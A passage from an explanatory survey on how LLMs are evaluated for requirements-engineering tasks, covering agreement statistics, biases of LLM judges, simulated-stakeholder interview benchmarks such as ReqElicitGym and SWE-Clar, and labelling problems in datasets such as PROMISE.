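The model and the people agreed on 62 of 90 answers, so p_o is 0.69. The people answered "flawed" 31% of the time and the model 56%. By chance they would both say "flawed" in 17% of cases and both say "fine" in 31%, which makes p_e 0.48. Kappa is therefore (0.69 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.40.

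Verbal labels for kappa add little information. For example, Lubos and colleagues call a kappa of 0.40 weak agreement, while *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls the same result moderate.

On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa takes this into account. In the quadratic version, each disagreement counts as the square of its distance:

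κ_w = 1 − (sum of observed squared distances) / (sum expected by chance)

Here are two imaginary raters who score 20 explanations and never go below 3:

| | Rater B: 3 | Rater B: 4 | Rater B: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Rater A: 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Rater A: 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two raters give the same score 13 times out of 20, and ordinary kappa is 0.45. All seven disagreements are by one point, so the differences add up to 7 points, against 20.8 expected by chance. Weighted kappa is 1 − 7/20.8, or 0.66. Because the same ratings give a much higher value on the weighted measure, a weighted kappa shouldn't be compared with an unweighted one.

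### The explanations in Study II

In Study II, the models also had to explain each link they proposed. Raters scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness and for evidence grounding, which is whether the linked texts support the explanation. The mean of the two scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.35 across models, prompts and kinds of link. A second author checked 10% of the cases, at most a few dozen explanations, and weighted kappa was 0.71. That is reasonable agreement and better evidence than Study I has, though the sample is small.

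These ratings cover only the explanations of links that the researchers had already judged valid, so a convincing explanation of a wrong link didn't count. Such an explanation is the worst case for a developer, who sees all five links and doesn't know which are wrong. The last column below shows an estimate of the ratings with explanations of invalid links included, assuming each would have scored 1. That assumption is harsh, but it fits the rubric's description of a 1 as incorrect or misleading.

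| Issue-to-chat links, 2026 | Valid links out of 45 | Mean rating, valid links only | Mean rating, all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | 35 | 4.35 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5, chain-of-thought | 41 | 4.11 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 30 | 4.16 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, chain-of-thought | 28 | 4.22 | 3.0 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly higher published rating than GPT-5.5, but a much lower one when invalid links are counted. Counting them also reverses the ranking of GPT-5.5's two prompts. GPT-5.5's published rating may have dropped under chain-of-thought prompting partly because the model found six more valid links, which may have been harder to explain. The two averages cover different sets of explanations, so they don't show which prompt produces better ones.

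### LLM judges

Human rating is slow and expensive, and raters get tired. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human rating is problematic. The paper reviews 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, of which 27 graded generated code and only four dealt with requirements.

The experiment by Lubos and colleagues, one of the four, takes its nine criteria from ISO 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering. Under these criteria, a requirement should be appropriate, complete, conforming, correct, feasible, necessary, singular, unambiguous and verifiable. The prompt contained a project description, the definition of one criterion and one requirement. Llama 2 had to answer yes or no, explain its answer and suggest a better version.

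The stopwatch requirements were easy material, and Llama 2 had generated them. On 63 requirements from a real smart-home project, kappa fell to 0.05. The model flagged 342 flaws, of which 299 were false alarms by the people's majority verdict. It classed two of the 63 requirements as verifiable, while the people classed 51 as verifiable. Lubos and colleagues emphasise recall, which was 0.89 for the stopwatch and 0.74 for the smart home, and conclude that the model can point reviewers to flaws. But the model flagged 60% of the smart-home items, and flagging items at random at that rate would give a recall of about 0.60.

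In a second phase, the participants saw the model's verdict and explanation before they answered. Kappa rose to 0.75 for the stopwatch and 0.22 for the smart home. Lubos and colleagues suggest that the explanations drew attention to flaws people had missed. That may be true for some items, but people may also have deferred to a confident answer, and the experiment cannot show which happened. The participants found most explanations plausible, including 70% of those about verifiability in the smart-home project, where they had disagreed with the model about nearly every requirement. Anyone who validates a model as a judge should therefore collect human ratings before showing the raters its output. *ImReq* (2026) presents a tool that rates requirements on all nine ISO criteria, gives a written reason for each rating and leaves developers to decide whether to adopt its rewrites. Leaving the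 decision to developers is a sensible safeguard, but a weaker one if they tend to accept whatever reason the tool gives.

Later results are often much better. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), Claude 3 Opus reached a kappa of 0.87 with human experts when the prompt included a codebook, which explains how to apply each criterion. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests models on software specification design and grades their responses against many small pass-or-fail criteria. Two human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, and a single LLM judgment agreed with a reviewer at 0.74 on average.

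*SLR-Eval* is also the best example of the scale that LLM judges make possible. It has nine LLM judgments for each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs, while the two reviewers checked 852 criterion evaluations. Paying people to judge the rest would be too expensive for any research group, especially if the work had to be repeated for each new model. The LLM judgments were also fairly repeatable, since all nine agreed on 86% of the pairs.

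Judges agree less with people when the criterion is a matter of taste. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), judges matched people well on whether an explanation of a software failure identified the cause and a useful action, but less well on whether it was brief enough, which people also disagreed about among themselves. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which covers everyday tasks rather than requirements, the correlation between judge and human scores was 0.58 for generated images but only 0.16 for invented acronyms. Of the criteria in Study I, structure would therefore be the safest to leave to a judge, and conciseness probably the riskiest.

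Models still don't always agree closely with experts when judging requirements. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) compared off-the-shelf models with expert labels for the quality of engineering requirements. It found that performance varied and recommends keeping a person in the review.

### Biases, and four judges on the same specifications

LLM judges can favour longer answers, the first of two answers, or text written by the same model. *QUARE* (2026), which compared three systems that generate requirements, found a bias more specific to requirements. Two people rated 74 of the requirements without knowing which system had written them, using the same rubric as the LLM judge. The people and the judge ranked the same system first on every criterion, but the judge's scores showed larger gaps between systems in verifiability and feasibility. The researchers attribute this to the judge reacting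 strongly to numbers and references to standards. For example, "The app shall open within 2 seconds" is more verifiable than "The app shall open quickly". But if no stakeholder mentioned two seconds, the model has invented a requirement, and the judge may reward it for that.

In *Agent4RE*, four models and a group of engineers judged the same specifications. Under the same instructions, each judge saw the generated specification next to the human-written one and gave a single rating for both similarity and quality. A "self-refined" specification is one that agents criticised and revised without human help.

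| Specifications written by | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, self-refined | 3.92 | 4.00 | 2.82 | 3.94 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4o, self-refined | 3.28 | 3.32 | 2.14 | 3.32 | 2.82 |
| Ministral3-8B, self-refined | 3.58 | 3.80 | 2.14 | 3.76 | 2.34 |
| Average of all 40 combinations | 3.12 | 3.17 | 2.06 | 3.18 | 2.41 |

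Scores from different judges can't be compared. GPT-5 was stricter than the engineers, and the other three were more lenient by 0.7 to 0.8 points. GPT-4.1 gave GPT-5's specifications the maximum score, so it couldn't score a better specification any higher.

The LLM judges and the engineers also rank the models differently, which a constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain. Three of the judges scored Ministral3-8B, a small model, well above GPT-4o, and a fourth, GPT-5, scored them equally. The engineers scored GPT-4o half a point higher. Agreement among several LLM judges therefore doesn't prove they are right, because they may share a preference that people don't have.

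Model judges may also score their own text higher. Averaged over the five methods, the engineers scored GPT-4.1's specifications 0.12 points above Gemini's. The gap was 0.41 points when GPT-4.1 was the judge, and there was almost no gap when Gemini was. With the other two judges, both OpenAI models like GPT-4.1, it was 0.19 and 0.24. These differences between averages could have other causes, but they are in the direction expected if judges favour their own text.

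The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier method is the baseline. Tang and colleagues report that their two enhanced versions beat the two earlier methods by about 0.8 points. The version with human feedback leads the simpler method by 0.93 points when engineers judge and by 0.57 when GPT-5 does. It leads the stronger method, a multi-agent system called iReDev, by 0.34 and 0.16. Part of any gain may also come from optimising for the test, because the agent that suggests revisions uses criteria, such as completeness and lack of ambiguity, that also appear in the judges' instructions.

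### When people disagree with each other

Researchers usually validate a judge by combining several human ratings into one pooled label, such as the median or the majority vote, and measuring how well the judge agrees with it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the review of 42 papers, shows how this can make the judge look better than it is.

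The median of several people's ratings is an easier target for a judge than any one person's rating, because it smooths out individual quirks. If three people rate a text 2, 3 and 4, a judge that answers 3 matches the median exactly, although two of the three people gave a different score. Comparing the judge's agreement with the median to the agreement between individual people therefore unfairly favors the judge. A fairer comparison holds out one person at a time and measures how well that person agrees with the median of the others.

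He and colleagues applied this to three existing datasets of code summaries, commit messages (the notes developers attach to code changes) and code readability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. GPT-4 was slightly worse than a person at judging how well a commit message explains the reason for a change. Its agreement with the pooled label was 0.75, while a held-out person's agreement with the others' median was 0.78. The human raters' agreement with each other was 0.69, which makes GPT-4 look better than a person, but that figure measures agreement between individuals rather than with a pooled label.

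The illusion that a model judges better than people is strongest for texts that people disagree about. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to be far ahead of the human raters when judging whether a summary covered the content. He and colleagues then replaced the model with one of the human raters and used only the other raters' scores to determine which summaries were disputed. The held-out rater appeared to be just as far ahead. If researchers select items because certain raters disagree on them, those raters will look worse than anyone whose scores were not used in the selection.

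Newer models didn't remove the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all since overtaken, each beat the older judges in at most four of nine comparisons. Even for code summaries on which all the raters agreed, the newer models' agreement with the human label on content was only 0.52 to 0.68. The researchers reused the older prompts unchanged, which may have held the newer models back.

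The same reasoning applies to requirements, although none of these datasets contains any. Lubos and colleagues labelled a requirement as flawed whenever there was no majority, so some of their "flaws" are disagreements between raters, and the model got credit for flagging them. *SLR-Eval* mostly avoids the problem because it compares a single judgment with a single reviewer's, and the two reviewers' judgments with each other. The held-out comparison needs at least four raters to work well, but *QUARE* and *SLR-Eval* had two, *Agent4RE* had three and Study I had one.

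## How can a model's skill at interviewing stakeholders be measured?

A model that sorts reviews or writes a specification is given text to work from, but a model that interviews stakeholders has to get its information by asking questions. If it never asks a salon owner whether customers may cancel a booking, the answer doesn't appear in the transcript, and a reader may not notice the gap. A test of interviewing therefore needs a record, hidden from the model, of what the stakeholder wants but hasn't said.

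The stakeholder's answers also vary. Every model receives the same reviews in a classification test, but two models interviewing a stakeholder may open with different questions, which lead to different conversations. Two people with the same needs will also answer the same question differently, and a talkative client can make a poor interviewer look good. Researchers can average out these differences by recruiting many people, which is expensive. The cheaper option is a simulated user, a language model that plays the stakeholder by fixed rules. It makes interviews easier to repeat and compare, but only helps if it behaves enough like a person.

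### How ReqElicitGym works

In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test around a simulated user. They started from 101 website descriptions in WebGen-Bench, a benchmark for models that build websites. Three doctoral students rewrote each description as a complete list of requirements, then wrote a short opening request that kept the main functions and left out the details. For example, a request might include a search function but not what users can search by. Every detail the request omits or leaves vague is a hidden requirement. There are 632 hidden requirements, from 2 to 12 per request, and each concerns interaction (how people use the site), content (what it displays) or style (how it looks).

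The simulated user begins with the short request. On each turn, the model under test must either ask exactly one question or end the interview, which lasts at most 20 turns. An LLM judge decides whether the question targets one of the hidden requirements that haven't come up yet. The simulated user receives this verdict and any matching requirement, then answers in one to three sentences. If nothing matches, it is instructed to say politely that it doesn't care about the matter. The simulated user doesn't volunteer requirements, so the model gets credit only for those it asks about.

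### Scoring a short interview

The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of hidden requirements that the interviewer finds. The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) rewards finding them early. It works like the NDCG score for ranked lists, with turns in place of ranks:

TKQR = [sum over turns 1 to n of h(i) / log₂(i + 1)] / [sum over turns 1 to min(n, K) of 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

Here n is the number of questions, K is the number of hidden requirements, and h(i) is 1 if question i uncovers a new requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The divisor is the score of an ideal interview, in which every question uncovers a new requirement until none are left.

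The effective strategy ratio is the share of questions of a given type that uncover something. A clarifying question asks about something the user has already said, while a probing question explores something new.

Suppose a client wants a website for searching stocks and generating reports. This request resembles an example in the paper, but the rest of the interview is invented. The four hidden requirements are that users search by company name, reports show price history, users can download reports, and pages have a dark background.

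| Turn | Topic of the question | Type | Hidden requirement found | Credit towards TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the search should work | Probing | Search by company name | 1 |
| 2 | Whether users need accounts | Probing | None | 0 |
| 3 | What a report should show | Probing | Price history | 0.50 |
| 4 | Whether "stocks" includes funds | Clarifying | None | 0 |

The interviewer found two of the four requirements, so the elicitation rate is 0.50. TKQR is 1.50 / 2.56, or 0.59. The effective strategy ratio is 0.67 for probing and 0 for clarifying.

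TKQR can reward stopping too early. If the interviewer had stopped after its opening question, its elicitation rate would have been 0.25, but its TKQR would have been 1, because the ideal interview would also have had just one question. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which introduced TKQR for questions that models ask before writing code, pairs it with a measure of whether the model stops after a reasonable number of rounds. ReqElicitGym has no such measure, so its TKQR is meaningful only alongside the elicitation rate.

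### What the models found

These results are from February 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. "Direct" means the model asked its question without reasoning first, and "CoT" stands for chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Turns: direct | Turns: CoT | Elicitation rate: direct | Elicitation rate: CoT | TKQR: direct | TKQR: CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 8.1 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
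| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best, with an elicitation rate of 0.32, or about two of the six hidden requirements in an average scenario. Some models stopped too soon to do well. Qwen3 asked about four questions, and since each question can uncover at most one requirement, it couldn't have found more than about two-thirds of them. Longer interviews didn't guarantee better results, though. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its 20 turns and found less than one requirement per interview.

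Jin and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting saves turns without reliably increasing discoveries. That is broadly right, although two of the seven models took slightly more turns with it. DeepSeek V3.2 took half as many turns but made about 40% fewer discoveries, so it saved turns partly by stopping too early.

The TKQR figures are harder to trust. Claude Opus 4.5 with chain-of-thought prompting found 7% of the hidden requirements, or about 44, in interviews of about six turns. Even if each of the 44 had come from the opening question of a different interview, the average TKQR would be about 0.15, but the paper reports 0.28. Perhaps repeated questions about the same requirement earned credit, which *ClarifyCodeBench* does not allow.

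The paper also describes its set-up inconsistently. It gives the number of models tested as six in one place and seven in others, and its tables list seven. It names the simulated user as GPT-5.1 in the introduction and GPT-5.2 in the implementation details. If GPT-5.2 is correct, one of the interviewers was questioning a copy of itself, though it gained no obvious benefit. The table of question types counts 437 questions from GPT-5.2, whereas 101 interviews of 20 turns would produce about 2,000. Probing succeeded more often than clarifying for every model, but the exact ratios mean little without an explanation for this discrepancy. The judge's instructions may also contribute to the difference between probing and clarifying, because they require a check against the hidden requirements only for probing questions.

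The clearest result is that the models found almost none of the style requirements. DeepSeek V3.2 found 48% of the interaction requirements and 46% of the content requirements, but only 1% of the style requirements, and no other model did better on style. Roughly a third of the hidden requirements concern style, so an interviewer that never asks about appearance can't score much above two-thirds.

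### Does the simulated user behave like a person?

To check the simulated user, Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with people, containing 555 interviewer turns. At each turn, the simulated user answered in place of the person, and the researchers compared whether each had revealed a requirement. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73. The simulated user revealed something the person had kept back in 8% of the relevant cases, and kept back something the person had revealed in 13%. The judge's decisions about which questions were relevant agreed with those of human experts with a kappa that was also 0.73.

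However, the two checks were separate. The replay used human verdicts to tell the simulated user whether each question was relevant, but the actual test uses the judge's verdicts, and the judge missed 9% of relevant questions. When the judge misses one, the simulated user says it doesn't care about something it is supposed to want, and a sensible interviewer drops the subject.

The "real users" were probably students playing a part. The scenarios (a hair salon and a chain of ski resorts) and the numbers of interviews (15 and 18) match those in *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), an earlier paper in which a chatbot based on GPT-4o interviewed students who had read a description of their role. Even these students did things that the simulated user's rules don't cover. One said they would have to check with their team which software the resorts already used. When the chatbot asked another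 how a customer would make a booking, the student didn't know and asked it for help.

Research on other tasks suggests that simulated users are often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users created an "easy mode" that raised the success rates of the systems under test. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between people and 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks. ReqElicitGym's simulated user could be easier or harder to interview than a real client. It always has definite requirements, which helps the interviewer, but it never volunteers information, whereas many clients would.

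A stronger check is whether interviewers that do well with simulated users also do well with people. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five AI interviewers, which conducted research interviews with 450 people and a set of simulated participants on three topics, including weight management. Across 12 measures, the correlation between results with people and results in simulation averaged 0.86. It was weaker for how comfortable participants felt (0.60), partly because people tended to report discomfort only after the interview, while simulated participants expressed it directly during the interview. All five interviewers used the same underlying model, so the study supports using simulation to compare interview methods more than models. Nobody has published a comparable check for requirements interviews.

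### Interviews with people playing stakeholders

In the LLMREI experiment, Korn and colleagues tried a three-sentence prompt and a long one with detailed interview guidelines. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on transcripts of student interviews, but dropped that version because it gave incoherent answers and once switched to another language.

Reviewers rated each interview for common mistakes, such as asking very long questions or failing to summarise at the end. Korn and colleagues compared these ratings with ratings of 18 earlier interviews that students had conducted after some training, and found a similar number of mistakes. This is a modest standard because the students were not professional interviewers. The comparison is also between typed and spoken interviews.

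They then checked how many requirements each interview brought out, from a list of 8 for the salon and 12 for the ski resorts. With the short prompt, the chatbot obtained 61% of them in full and another 13% in part, which together make up the headline figure of 73.7%. There is no corresponding figure for the human interviewers. The researchers judged only the summary of each interview, so a requirement that came up in conversation but not in the summary counted as missed.

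The long prompt did no better at finding requirements, although it reduced mistakes somewhat. With the short prompt, 15% of the chatbot's questions suggested ideas of its own, such as a loyalty scheme for the salon, compared with 10% with the long prompt. These suggestions can help a client who hasn't thought about the matter, but they can also add requirements to the specification that the client would never have asked for. ReqElicitGym would give the loyalty scheme no credit unless it was on the list.

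### What counts as a missed requirement?

ReqElicitGym gives no credit for sensible questions about matters that aren't on its list. An interviewer that asks about refunds, data protection or access for blind users when discussing an online shop may be doing excellent work, but if the original description didn't mention these things, the simulated user says it doesn't care. The models scored lowest on e-commerce sites, with an average elicitation rate of 0.05, and highest on dashboards, with 0.27. Language models are familiar with online shops, so the low score may arise because there are so many reasonable questions to ask about them that few match the list. A human analyst's score would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give one.

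Jin and colleagues defend the design by arguing that early requests for websites really are vague and that websites involve both functions and qualities. They also point out that the annotators followed written guidelines and removed only details that an interview would normally have to settle. One author then checked every scenario in three rounds, and the number of problems fell from 26 to 9 to 0. They accept that the construction may make the task somewhat easier, since the opening request still mentions all the main functions. Their defense gives good reasons to trust that the hidden requirements are consistent with the original descriptions, but it doesn't address good questions about matters the descriptions don't cover.

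An interviewer can learn about style preferences by asking about appearance, even though nobody could infer from a request for a stock website that the client wants a dark background. A later system from the same group shows that such questions earn credit. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents this system, OntoAgent, which chooses its questions from a tree of topics. The top level consists of interaction, content and style. Below these are functions such as search, and below each function are details to ask about, such as filters. After each answer, the system re-ranks the remaining details and drops branches that the client has ruled out.

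The table compares OntoAgent with other ways of instructing an interviewer. All of them used GPT-5.1, according to the paper, but the plain prompt's scores by type are identical to those reported earlier for GPT-5.2.

| Method | Elicitation rate | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 | below 0.01 |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
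| LLMREI, short prompt | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Prompt based on common interviewer mistakes | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| OntoAgent | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The three-sentence LLMREI prompt triples the score of the plain one, so the low rates in the original study don't show the best those models could do. The same prompt scored far lower here than in the interviews with students, even though this test used a newer model. The two tests differ in their lists, their scoring and the person or model answering, so an elicitation rate from one is a poor guide to results on the other.

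OntoAgent's lead over the prompt based on common mistakes comes almost entirely from style. It is slightly ahead on interaction and slightly behind on content. This matters because the researchers set OntoAgent's three top-level topics by hand, and the test uses the same three as its categories. The rest of the tree came from the training portion of WebGen-Bench, whose test portion supplied the scenarios. Keeping the two portions apart prevents OntoAgent from memorising answers, but it still learns what WebGen-Bench descriptions usually contain. That is a fair advantage, since an experienced web analyst also works from a mental checklist. However, it makes the score of 0.69 weak evidence of how OntoAgent would perform on hospital software, for example.

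The tree did work with other models, with elicitation rates from 0.55 to 0.68 across six alternatives to GPT-5.1. In a small study, six students played the salon and ski-resort stakeholders and rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the next best method. But these ratings are opinions about the interviews, and the researchers didn't report how many requirements each method brought out.

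### Newer models and real commissions

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which used 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The hidden requirements came from the original clients' requests and their conversations with freelancers, which is closer to practice than deleting details from a finished description. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, questioned a simulated client with no limit on how long they could continue.

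A supervisor model checked each of the client's replies before the interviewer saw it. It asked for changes to 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46% of those went from wrong to right, so the supervisor corrected errors in about 6% of all replies. ReqElicitGym has no such check on its simulated user's replies.

By the end of the questioning, the models had obtained complete information on 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They then scored between 72% and 88% on questions about what the software should do. These scores are higher partly because they cover requirements that were never hidden and include half marks for incomplete answers. They also include marks for correct inferences. An interviewer that can work out a detail from the client's files doesn't need to ask about it, but an elicitation rate would count that detail as missed.

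Li and colleagues also measured what the interview contributed to the finished software. They did this with two of the cheaper models, which built each program under three conditions. The figures are the share of tasks in which the program passed every test:

| Model | No contact with the client | After an interview | Complete requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
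| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

This comparison avoids some of the problems with counting questions, because irrelevant questions don't raise the pass rate and correct guesses don't lower it. The interviews clearly helped, but supplying the complete requirements raised the pass rate by another 26 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 32 for GLM-5.3 Flash. When the models could ask further questions while coding, their pass rates fell to 26% and 13%, possibly because they confused earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

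## What do the test datasets contain, and can their labels be trusted?

Building a new test from real commissions, as the makers of SWE-Clar did, is slow and expensive. Most studies reuse texts that somebody else collected and labelled, often many years ago. A few sets come up again and again:

| Set | Date | Size | Source of the text | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMISE NFR | 2007 | 625 requirements | 15 student projects | Functional, or one of eleven non-functional classes |
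| SecReq | Early 2010s | 510 requirements | Three collections from industry | Concerns security or not |
| PURE | 2017 | 34,268 sentences | 79 public requirements documents | None |
| App reviews by request (Study I) | 2018 | 2,912 reviews | About ten apps | Feature request, bug report or other |
| App reviews by quality (Study I) | 2017 | 4,000 sentences | Two apps | Five types of NFR |

Most later datasets build on PROMISE NFR, usually shortened to PROMISE. *Replication in Requirements Engineering* (Abualhaija, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) reports that graduate students both created and labelled its requirements. The projects include a battleship game, a film-streaming site and a scheduling system for nursing students. Of the 625 requirements, 255 are functional and 370 are non-functional. *What Works Better?* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2017) lists eleven non-functional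 classes: availability, look and feel, maintainability, operability, performance, scalability, security, usability, fault tolerance, portability, and legal and licensing. Portability has only one requirement, which can distort a macro average. The study was an entry in a data challenge at the field's main conference in 2017, which renewed interest in PROMISE ten years after its release.

SecReq is closer to practice. *How Effective are Generative Large Language Models in Performing Requirements Classification?* (Alhoshan, Ferrari and Zhao, 2025) traces it to a study that trained a classifier to recognise security-relevant requirements from the software industry.

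PURE is a collection of requirements documents that are not labelled for classification. *Generating domain models from natural language text using NLP* (Bozyigit, Bardakci and colleagues, 2024) found that some of the documents follow a template, others are free prose, and some include images or explanations unrelated to what the system does. Researchers must pick out and label sentences before they can test a classifier on PURE, so two papers that report results on it may have used quite different data. One labelled set, FR_NFR, contains 6,118 requirements from PURE and other documents. *Ask the Peers* (2026) used 637 non-functional requirements from 14 PURE projects. The researchers used a language model to help extract the statements and another prompt to propose the labels, then reviewed the results themselves. This saves a lot of work, but if reviewers tend to accept what a model proposes,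 the labels will favour models that classify in the same way.

The two app-review sets come from earlier studies, where researchers labelled the reviews by hand. Study I used only part of each set, 512 reviews for request types and 1,278 for NFR types. Mallya and colleagues say at one point that each set covers about a dozen apps, but they mention only two when they describe the second set in detail, one for books and one for communication. Study I's scores for NFR types therefore depend on reviews of two apps.

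Several newer sets contain PROMISE. PROMISE_exp, from 2019, adds 344 requirements from 34 further documents, and PROMISE+ extends the collection to 79 projects. NICE, from 2025, relabels an enlarged PROMISE and allows several labels per requirement. Nguyen (2026), in *Requirement Classification*, merged PROMISE_exp with FR_NFR and other sets into 14,739 statements and relabelled them by hand. A model that does well on PROMISE, PROMISE_exp and NICE has therefore done well largely on the same requirements. For this reason, *Ask the Peers* treats its comparison of PROMISE with PROMISE+ as a sensitivity check rather than an independent replication. The overlap is more serious when a model is trained on one of these sets and tested on another, because it may already have seen many of the test items with their answers.

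### What 62 public datasets cover

Motger, Catot and Franch (2025) catalogued the public datasets used in this research in *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering*. They searched four literature databases in September 2025 and found 160 studies after removing duplicates. Of these, 66 applied language models to requirements work and used or mentioned relevant data. They excluded 21 of the 66 because they could not obtain the paper or its data, sometimes because of confidentiality and sometimes because of a broken link. The remaining 45 studies used 62 datasets.

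The datasets cover requirements engineering unevenly. About 39% support requirements management, mostly linking requirements or finding conflicts between them, and 29% support analysis, such as classification. Only two support elicitation, and neither contains interviews or workshop records. ReqElicitGym and SWE-Clar, which appeared after the search, have narrowed that gap. Two-thirds of the datasets consist of conventional requirements and 13% of user reviews, while user stories make up less than 5%, although many teams write them. No dataset covers one project from its first interviews through to its requirements and tests.

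Software, healthcare and railways are the most common domains. Of the 62 datasets, 58 are entirely in English, three are in Chinese and one is in English and French. They therefore provide little evidence of how well a model would work for a team that writes its requirements in another language, such as German or Portuguese.

More than half of the datasets have no stated licence, including 15 of the 21 from 2025. A researcher who corrects the labels in one of these may not have the right to publish the corrected version. Only 11 of the 62 datasets appear unchanged in more than one of the 45 studies. Even the two most popular, PURE and PROMISE, appear in only five and four studies, so few results can be compared on the same data.

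The catalogue leaves out datasets that exist only in online repositories or that nobody has yet used with a language model. Datasets are also easy to mix up. The catalogue's entry for SecReq cites a 2019 collection of security requirements from open-source projects, not the industrial set that Alhoshan and colleagues used. Readers comparing two "SecReq" scores should check which data each one comes from.

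### Functional, non-functional or both?

Labels for requirements are uncertain because experts disagree about the categories. Abualhaija and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a system back up customer data every two hours. Under one published definition, this requirement is non-functional because it concerns reliability. Under another, it is both functional and non-functional, because backing up data is a function and "every two hours" describes how well the system must perform it. Neither definition is generally accepted, so the label depends on what the annotator was taught.

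PROMISE allows only one label per requirement. One requirement for the film site is that an administrator can add or remove films in under five minutes, and that the site stores the new information in its database and makes it available. The original label is "performance". The time limit justifies that label, but most of the sentence describes functions, and a model that answers "functional" gets no credit.

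In 2019, Dalpiaz, Dell'Anna and colleagues relabelled PROMISE to deal with such cases in *Requirements Classification with Interpretable Machine Learning and Dependency Parsing*. They simplified a scheme from *Dataset for a requirements modeling language and the Desiree framework*, in which Feng-Lin Li, Horkoff and colleagues had reclassified PROMISE's non-functional requirements. The annotators judged separately whether each requirement had a functional aspect and whether it had a quality aspect, instead of choosing one label. Under this rule, the item about films has both.

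| | Original PROMISE | Relabelled in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional only | 255 | 230 |
| Non-functional (quality) only | 370 | 302 |
| Both | not possible | 80 |
| Neither | not possible | 13 |

At least 93 requirements, or 15% of the set, therefore changed category. The true number may be higher, because moves in opposite directions between the two pure categories could cancel out.

The new labels were hard to agree on too. Before any discussion, the two annotators gave the same answer about functional aspects for only 45% of the PROMISE requirements. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.38, and a value below zero means less agreement than chance would produce. Random mistakes are unlikely to cause this, so the two were probably applying different rules. Dalpiaz and colleagues explain that their annotators learned the task on PROMISE. On quality aspects, the annotators agreed 84% of the time.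 They later settled every dispute by discussion, sometimes with a third person. This makes the final labels more consistent, but another group could have settled on a different rule.

Some disagreements between annotators come from missing knowledge rather than competing definitions. Abualhaija and colleagues mention requirements that refer to "STANAG 4609". An annotator who doesn't know whether this is a technical standard or a regulation can't tell whether the requirement is about compatibility or legal compliance. Most public datasets present each requirement as an isolated sentence, so neither the annotator nor the model can check the rest of the document for an explanation.

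Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, relabelled PROMISE again to match the 2023 edition of ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality. This reduced the classes from twelve to nine. GPT-4o's weighted F1 was 0.76 on the original labels and 0.905 on the new ones. They suggest the original labels follow the 2011 edition of the standard, while GPT-4o learned mostly from more recent text.

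That explanation doesn't fit the dates. PROMISE is four years older than the 2011 edition, and DeepSeek-V3, which came out after GPT-4o, scored 0.92 on the original labels. A simpler explanation is that nine broad classes are easier to tell apart than twelve, especially without "look and feel", which overlaps with usability. Still, GPT-4o's score rose by more than 14 points without any change to the model, and many of the differences that papers report between models are smaller than that.

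### How wrong labels limit a perfect model

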